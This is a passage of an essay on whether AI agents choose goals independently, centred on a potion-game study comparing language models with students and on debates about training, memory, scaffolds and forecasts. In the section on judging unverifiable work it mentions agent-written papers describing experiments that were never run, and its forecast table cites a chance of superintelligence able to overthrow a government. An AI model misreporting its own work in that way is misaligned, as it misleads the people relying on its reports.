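Claude's runs are harder to explain. The median run also had an entropy of 0, but its success rate was 0%. No potion has more than 24 possible orders, so a run like this must have repeated orders that had already failed, even though the prompt listed those failures. In all 50 runs, Claude chose the first potion on the list most often. Its answers were valid, so formatting errors don't explain these results.

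*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models similarly favor whatever comes first. When two options were equally rewarding, people split their choices almost evenly. Models nearly always started with the first option, and one or two early wins were enough to keep them choosing it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception. It tried nearly as many potions as people did, repeated its previous choice about as often (53% of the time, compared with 54% for people), and learned almost every recipe. Whatever limited the other models therefore doesn't limit all language models.

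No player did well on the two new potions. People averaged 15% and Gemini 9%, when guessing would give about 8%.

#### Fifty runs are not fifty people

Molinaro and colleagues report that runs of the same model varied little, which is clearly true of test scores but less true of other measures. The standard deviation of test scores was 32 percentage points among people and between 3 and 12 among runs of any one model. But success on the free turns varied more among Qwen's runs than among people, because some runs found a recipe early and others didn't.

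One would also expect low variation from running a single model repeatedly. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) makes this point about a language experiment, in which differences between runs are noise around one fixed judgment, while differences between people reflect different interpretations. A better human equivalent of 50 GPT-5 runs might be one student playing 50 times and forgetting each game.

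The amount of noise also depends on the model. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated runs of GPT-5.2 reproduced 72% of the variability among people, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 38% and Claude Opus 10%.

### How the students chose

Many students worked on one potion until they had solved it, then moved on to another. Once they knew all the recipes, they cycled through them. Some used the later turns to test their memory.

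To explain these choices, Molinaro and colleagues proposed that people track progress that does not yet show in their results. Someone trying to open a combination lock fails every time until the last, but each failure rules out a combination. For an unsolved potion, the share of the work remaining is

$$1 - \frac{\text{orders tried}}{\text{orders possible}},$$

and it drops to 0 once the player finds the recipe. After nine different failures on a two-ingredient potion, for example, it is 0.25. Students tended to choose potions they had rarely made successfully but were close to solving. In a comparison of five formulas, one that combined past success with this hidden progress explained the largest share of behavior (63%). A formula based on visible improvement explained 12%.

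*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* distinguishes acting in order to learn from learning while acting, and the potion game is a good example of the difference. A student who leaves a solved potion for an unsolved one gives up a certain success to learn something. GPT-5 learned a recipe while playing, but what it didn't know seems to have had little influence on what it did next.

Some students were not curious either. A group of eight kept returning to a few potions they could already make. They succeeded on 67% of their free turns but scored only 46% on the test. One student in the study said, "I used the one that let me win each time," which would describe GPT-5's strategy equally well.

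### Changing the prompt and the story

Molinaro and colleagues tried several ways to make the models choose more like people. In one version, the prompt asked for up to 100 words of step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Another told the model that it was a university student taking part in a study for course credit. A third kept the structure of the game but replaced potions with acrobatic moves. The entropy of goal choice changed as follows:

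| Version | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.51 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.70 |
| Student persona | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1.56 |
| Acrobatics | 0.00 | 0.13 | 1.02 |

None of these changes stopped GPT-5 from favoring the same potion. Reasoning raised its success on free turns to 99% and its test score to 32%, still half the human score. The persona made Gemini cycle through the goals about ten times per game, compared with twice for the average person, which made it less like the students it was supposed to imitate.

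The researchers conclude that reasoning brought limited improvement. That seems too negative for Qwen, whose entropy more than tripled and whose test score doubled from 19% to 38%.

In the acrobatics version, Claude's success rate on free turns rose from 7% to 45%, but it still hardly ever changed goals. In a version with made-up words, where the player combines "blickets" to make a "dax", its success rate was only 17%. The wording therefore affected whether Claude could solve the problem it had picked, but had little effect on how often it picked another.

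Randomness accounted for Centaur's apparent breadth. When the researchers set the temperature to 0, its entropy fell from 1.41 to 0.01.

#### Filling fishing nets

The second task tested when players give up on a goal. In each of 300 rounds, the player gets offers of crab, octopus and fish, in amounts that change gradually and sometimes suddenly. A net can hold only one kind of animal, and a full net earns a point. Switching to another animal empties the net, so the player must decide whether a better offer is worth losing the current catch.

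People stay with a poor choice for too long in this game. Gemini and Qwen had about the same bias, GPT-5 had a stronger one, and Claude had the strongest, switching in only 10 of 40 runs and only once in each of those. Centaur switched too readily and filled about 20 nets, roughly half as many as people.

Despite its inflexibility, GPT-5 filled only slightly fewer nets, an average of 36.7 compared with 38.6 for people and 39.0 for Gemini. Unlike the potion prompt, the fishing prompt included an instruction to score as many points as possible.

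#### GPT-5.4 on the students' website

The students had clicked on pictures, while the models had read text. To remove this difference, the researchers rebuilt the students' website, gave GPT-5.4 the original instructions, and had it play by operating a browser.

GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 in one important way, which was that it tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they had worked. It had an entropy of 0.30, succeeded on 27% of its free turns and scored 18% on the test. Some of this could be due to trouble reading the screen, which the text version was designed to avoid. But the difference in format evidently doesn't explain why the choices weren't humanlike.

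### Whether more reasoning would help

GPT-5 played at "minimal" reasoning effort in the main experiment instead of the default, "medium", so its results there are a poor measure of what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* says the minimal setting uses few or no reasoning tokens and advises against it for multi-step planning.

An earlier study suggests that reasoning can greatly improve exploration. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. In 500 turns, people found an average of 42 elements, GPT-4o found 35, and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, found 177. o1 was better than people at favoring elements that would open up many further combinations, such as "human", which leads to 83 new elements, while "alien"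 leads to one.

Reasoning models also do well at figuring out unfamiliar games. *Reason to Play* (2026) measured how many steps players needed to win each level for the first time. Frontier models came close to the human pattern, far closer than conventional reinforcement learning programs did.

But in both cases the players were given a goal, which was to discover elements in *Little Alchemy* and to win levels in the other games. These results show that reasoning helps a model explore in pursuit of a goal, which is different from deciding that something is worth exploring.

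The evidence from the potion game is mixed. A hundred words of reasoning helped Qwen but made GPT-5 slightly more repetitive, and GPT-5.4 was repetitive even at medium effort. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that allowing reasoning models to reason strengthened their bias against exploring, even though they mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning. The strength of a model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with how new or rare its choices were. That changed when the researchers gave it a tool for estimating uncertainty, so the models may have lacked a good way to tell which options were informative.

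The near-zero entropy has been found in GPT-5 at only one setting. Running GPT-5 at high effort on the original text game would test whether the result holds at another setting, but no one has done this yet.

### Nobody said that learning mattered

The prompt described a game about creating potions and asked the models which potion to create. GPT-5 created potions very successfully. It had no way to know that a test was coming, so it is hard to fault it for ignoring a goal that only the researchers knew about.

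The students' instructions didn't tell them to learn all the recipes either, and they got no bonus for success, but most tried to learn them anyway. They got slightly more encouragement than the text models, including being told that the game would become clearer as they kept trying and that they could repeat a potion or choose a different one. GPT-5.4 still stuck to its choices when it was given the same lines.

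Students in a psychology study also have expectations that a prompt leaves out. They may assume that a game with six potions is about all six, or get bored. This difference matters for independent work because an employee who has to be told that learning the job is useful needs more supervision than one who assumes it. Adding one sentence to the prompt, such as "learn as much as you can", would still be valuable. If GPT-5 then learned every recipe, its problem would be a missing assumption that people could easily supply, rather than an inability to explore.

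The game is also less demanding than most open-ended work, because players choose from a list of six goals and learn immediately whether each attempt succeeded. Coding agents that built the same familiar program in run after run had no such list, so their repetition may have a different cause.

### Different choices and bad choices

Most of the study's statistics measure how much models differ from people, and a difference is not in itself a flaw. Gemini's near-perfect test score and abandoning a fishing net at the right moment are both departures from human behavior. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that matching people is not always desirable.

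*Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song et al., 2025) compared tasks invented by people and by GPT-4o. The model's tasks were less social, less physical and more abstract, and they did not reflect personal values even when the prompt supplied those values. But raters found the model's tasks more fun and more novel than the human ones.

Calling a choice bad requires a standard other than resemblance to people, and the potion game offers two: the number of flasks filled and the number of recipes learned. GPT-5 easily filled more flasks than the students but learned far fewer recipes. Which standard is better depends on the player's purpose. GPT-5 would suit a factory that needs only one potion, while Gemini or a student would suit anyone who might later need the other five.

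The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 are stronger evidence of poor judgment, because these models did worse than the students on both counts. Repeating an order that has already failed neither fills a flask nor rules out anything new. All of these models are several months or several generations old, and the one that did best was among the oldest, so this study is a poor basis for guessing how current models would play.

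## Why models might lack independence, and the replies

In a typical run of the potion game, GPT-5 made one potion 144 times, while most students tried to learn all six recipes. This might be because training mostly rewards a model for succeeding at the task it is given. The model may also have had no goal beyond the one it read into the prompt, or the researchers may have set its reasoning effort too low. Each explanation is an example of a more general argument about independence and suggests a different remedy.

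### Training rewards solving tasks, not choosing them

Nachkov and colleagues blame training for the calculators and prime checkers that their agent kept writing. Their argument runs:

1. Models become good at what their training rewards.
2. Training rewards them for solving tasks that somebody else has set.
3. Therefore models are good at solving tasks but have no comparable skill at choosing them.

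The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that models "can ask powerful questions." Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This shows how far a model can get with an assigned goal, but not that it can ask powerful questions itself.

Models do sometimes have skills that nobody deliberately taught them. Gemini 2.5 Pro spread its practice across the potions almost as widely as the students did, and probably nobody had trained it to do so. More importantly, the argument is about how companies train models now. Nachkov and colleagues think a method like GRPO, which already teaches models to reason, could also teach them to choose.

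In GRPO, a model attempts one problem several times and software gives each attempt a score $r_i$. The attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight attempts at a math problem are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. To train choosing, the model could propose eight tasks instead of eight answers. The hard part is scoring them, because somebody has to decide what makes a task worth doing.

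Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer and 2024 Turing Award winner, would reward agents for learning itself. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, an interview with 金 (2026), he describes how babies drop a problem once it stops teaching them anything and move on to another. An agent's reward could, for example, be its success rate on a task after practice minus its rate before. Improving from 20% to 50% would earn 0.3, while writing a tenth palindrome checker or attempting an impossible task would earn 0. This would discourage familiar exercises, but an agent could still earn a steady reward by memorizing telephone directories.

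Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, thinks people would probably still be involved. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he asks who would generate the training data if every engineer at the AI companies went on vacation. But engineers who train an agent to choose well and then leave it alone aren't supervising it, just as a parent who teaches a child to find useful things to do isn't supervising the adult.

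It would be a bigger problem if engineers had to teach models how to choose projects in each kind of work separately. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes companies doing something like this for ordinary skills, by building practice environments for web browsers and Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Until someone trains a model to pick good programming projects, nobody will know whether it would also pick good biology projects.

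### Learning on the job

A mediocre new employee can be excellent six months later. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that language models can't improve like this:

1. To do most jobs well, a worker has to keep getting better at that particular job.
2. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it works.
3. Written notes can't hold most of what a worker learns through practice.
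4. Therefore a model can't fill most jobs, even if it can do many of the tasks in them.

Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the result, its later suggestions improved, but the improvement was gone by the next session. He compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone in a way nobody would learn from. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has to play from those alone.

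Notes change a model's prompt but not its weights. Changing the prompt alone can improve the output, as edits to agents' memories did on the simulated island.

The island notes, however, described techniques that fit in a few sentences. Patel's programming example is less apt. Claude Code sometimes undid an optimization they had worked out together because the session summary left out the reason for it. A better summary would have prevented that, and many of the shops' problems were similar. Mona, for example, could have kept a list of its bread orders. An editor's feel for what an audience enjoys is closer to playing the saxophone, and Patel still hired a person for that kind of work.

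Sutton doesn't count notes as learning. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer pointed out that assistants store memories about their users, he answered, "Their weights never change." He's right about the weights, but the island agents got better anyway, so the question is how much an agent can improve through notes. Changing the weights during work can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton considers this "totally curable".

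#### What changed Patel's mind

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. That December, he wrote that this might take another five to ten years. On November 13, 2026, he said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that models lack basic learning abilities, and said of GPT-6 that "it can't be my video editor." But he had changed his view of AI research. He now thought agents might make rapid progress in it by trying enormous numbers of ideas, much as they have in mathematics, because software can measure whether a new training method works. The better models that resulted could then learn in ways that today's can't.

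Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. If he's right, the lack of learning on the job is a temporary obstacle that agents could help remove. But people would be giving those agents both their goal, a better model, and their measure of success.

### Goals from somewhere else

Sutton also has a more fundamental objection, which he put to Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

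1. A goal is something a system tries to bring about in the world, and it makes some actions better than others.
2. Predicting the next token doesn't change the world.
3. Therefore a language model has no goal, and no reply it could give is the right one.

Patel objected that a model that earns a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad surely has the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that people had given it that goal, and that doing mathematics is different from learning how the physical world behaves.

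After that answer, Sutton's complaint is that models' goals come from others, rather than that models have none. His original complaint applies to a model that has only learned to imitate text. Reinforcement learning adds a standard of success during training, and an agent's output can delete a file or order 3,000 rubber gloves.

Human goals also have outside causes. Evolution gave people hunger, and many doctors got the idea of studying medicine from a parent. In reinforcement learning, a designer normally chooses the agent's reward. If a goal had to originate inside the system, neither people nor Sutton's own agents would have goals.

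Sutton's recent work suggests judging an agent's independence by whether it sets its own subproblems, rather than by where its reward comes from. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, reports on Sutton's design for an agent called OaK ("Options and Knowledge"). The agent gets its reward from outside but sets its own subproblems, learning a skill for bringing about each feature of its situation that matters. An agent in a kitchen might practice opening the refrigerator before anyone asks for milk. Sutton admits that nobody can build the full design yet, but language model agents already do something similar in words. The island agent, for example, decided to try climbing the Spire though nobody had mentioned it, failed, and came back to it after a reset.

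People have needs, such as hunger, that renew their goals without a written reminder. The island agent, by contrast, would probably have forgotten the Spire if its notes had not mentioned it. Training does leave some lasting tendencies, such as Claude's habit of building the Game of Life on an empty computer. This habit looks more like a default than an ambition, because a short instruction was enough to change how Claude spent its effort.

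#### Borrowing from human text

Franceschelli and Musolesi use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three forms of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing style or field, and transforming the field so that new kinds of ideas become possible. They believe agents can do the first two but not the third, because a model samples from patterns in human language. GPT-5.2, for example, derived a new formula in theoretical physics by finding a pattern in simpler expressions and extending it.

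A model of human language isn't necessarily limited to the kinds of ideas people have already had. Franceschelli and Musolesi acknowledge that further training can push a model away from what it learned from people. Even if they are right that current models have this limit, it affects very little ordinary work, because jobs such as managing a café don't require new kinds of ideas.

### Judging work that software can't check

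An agent working alone has to decide when its work is good enough. If no program can check the work, the agent has to rely on its own judgment, and agents tend to be too lenient with themselves. So they will be much less independent outside fields like mathematics and programming. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects this pattern, with the best results where answers can be verified and many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. The papers that described experiments their agents had never run strongly support the claim about leniency.

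A poor judge does more damage when good ideas are rare. Suppose one in 20 of an agent's ideas is good. If the agent judged them with the error rates of The AI Scientist's automatic reviewer (17% wrong rejections and 52% wrong acceptances), the share of good ideas among those it approved would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.83}{0.05 \times 0.83 + 0.95 \times 0.52} \approx 8\%,$$

barely better than the 5% it started with.

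People aren't much better individually. With the error rates from the NeurIPS experiment, one human committee would raise the share to only 13%. But if three committees made their mistakes independently and an idea had to pass all three, the share would be 54%. Real committees share some prejudices, so the benefit would be smaller, and probably smaller still for three copies of one model. Much of a scientist's apparent good judgment may come from having colleagues who make different mistakes.

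Agents can also build partial checks for themselves. Referees' criticisms in the community of 936 agents were unreliable until an editor turned them into programs and ran them. But an agent first has to work out what to measure. In an objection that Patel discusses, Cindy Wu argues that most of the work in building general AI is turning fuzzy ideas into measures that a system can't game.

Patel lists measures he thinks would work for AI research, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These are good tests, but a person thought of them. His answer also doesn't help much in fields where evidence arrives slowly. In a 2026 interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, discuss how confirming the value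 of a new concept can take a century. Riemann presented his geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Einstein used it in general relativity in 1915. No reward signal in 1854 could have reflected its later use in physics, so people face this difficulty too.

### When the scaffold is to blame

In the arguments so far, the problem lies in the model, but people who build agents often attribute it to the scaffold, the software around the model. If a model fails in one scaffold and succeeds in another that gives it no help with the task itself, the failure did not show a lack of ability. This has happened often enough that scaffolds may also have caused some of the failures in experiments on independence.

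The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that players get no instructions. They have to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan their moves. People can solve all of the games.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that the scaffold strongly affected performance. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other compressed long histories instead of losing them. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

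ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves its reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) adds that it did so with the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold.

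| Model | Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | 70.3% | 100% |

More reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra a lot in the standard scaffold but made no real difference with the adapter. The model was probably using much of the extra reasoning there to work out again what it had already worked out and lost. The costs at medium effort also fit this explanation, at about $48,000 for the standard test and $19,000 for the adapter test.

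#### What counts as help

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software for Astra's score. That goes too far, because the adapter contains no information about the games. A chess player would also do worse if someone erased their memory of the game after each move, and nobody would credit the player's win to whoever stopped erasing it. The improvement from 62.7% to 70.3% in the standard scaffold also suggests that the newer model was itself better.

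A scaffold counts as human input when it supplies a goal, context, prompting or a check that the agent would otherwise have to provide. A scaffold that just saves the agent's own reasoning supplies none of these. An automatic message telling the agent to continue is prompting, even if it would suit any task. A developer who studied the public games and added a tool for tracking movable blocks would be supplying context, even if the tool never mentioned a particular game.

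By this standard, GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score is a real success at working without instructions, and strong evidence against the view that models need people to explain an unfamiliar situation to them. But the games still have goals set by their designers. The model has to discover how to win, and moving to the next level confirms that it has. An agent in an empty folder has no built-in goal to discover. Marcus also points out that nobody yet knows how robust these abilities are outside the benchmark.

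Poor memory doesn't explain the worst choices in the other experiments either. GPT-5 kept making the same potion even though it could see its full record, and a second scaffold made no major difference in the AI Village. A scaffold can plausibly explain why an agent forgets what it was doing, but it is a weaker explanation when the agent remembers and still does something pointless.

### Whether a person would pass the same test

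A person with no instructions, no upbringing and no colleagues would not get much done. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how people learn to hunt seals in the Arctic when he interviewed Sutton. A hunter has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous. Nobody could reason all this out alone, so each generation copies its elders and perhaps makes a few adjustments.

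Sutton agreed with this account but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error, which people share with other animals. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without copying anyone. A newborn would therefore pass the part of the test that is hardest for language models, because it acts without a prompt, but it would fail the part on useful work, which models are good at.

A fair test of independence would involve giving a person and a model no assignment and observing what each does. Both could draw on what they had already learned. Training on human writing does some of what school and upbringing do for a person, so relying on it shouldn't count against the model.

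An adult has advantages over a model even without instructions. An employee with nothing to do gets bored, worries about looking idle and has rent to pay, all of which push the employee to find work. Someone with a secure income and nobody to answer to might write a novel or watch television for a month. People vary a great deal in initiative, and an agent shouldn't have to match the most driven of them to count as independent.

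Researchers could easily get a human baseline by paying people to spend 30 hours on the simulated island, or by giving them a hospital's staffing records and the instruction "Do what you want." Some would surely read a few files and do nothing, as most of the agents did. The potion game did include people, and they explored more widely than the models. That is a reason to think the gap in initiative is real, at least for the older models in that study.

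### Forecasts of full automation

Experts who agree about what models can do today still disagree widely about the next few years. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, covers a more alarming forecast by Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models from human feedback.

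| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 1 in 3 chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | About a 20% chance of the same explosion before 2029; median date of 2040 for full automation |
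| Richard Sutton | General AI in perhaps 5, 10 or even 20 years |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could keep speeding up AI research without much more computing power. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it could. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects current weaknesses, such as needing too much data to learn, to disappear fairly quickly afterward. These weaknesses include much of what Patel complained about in 2025.

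These forecasts are about how capable AI will be, and it could become extremely capable without choosing its own goals. A company could automate every job while its owners still decide what it makes. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone will still have to give them these tasks.
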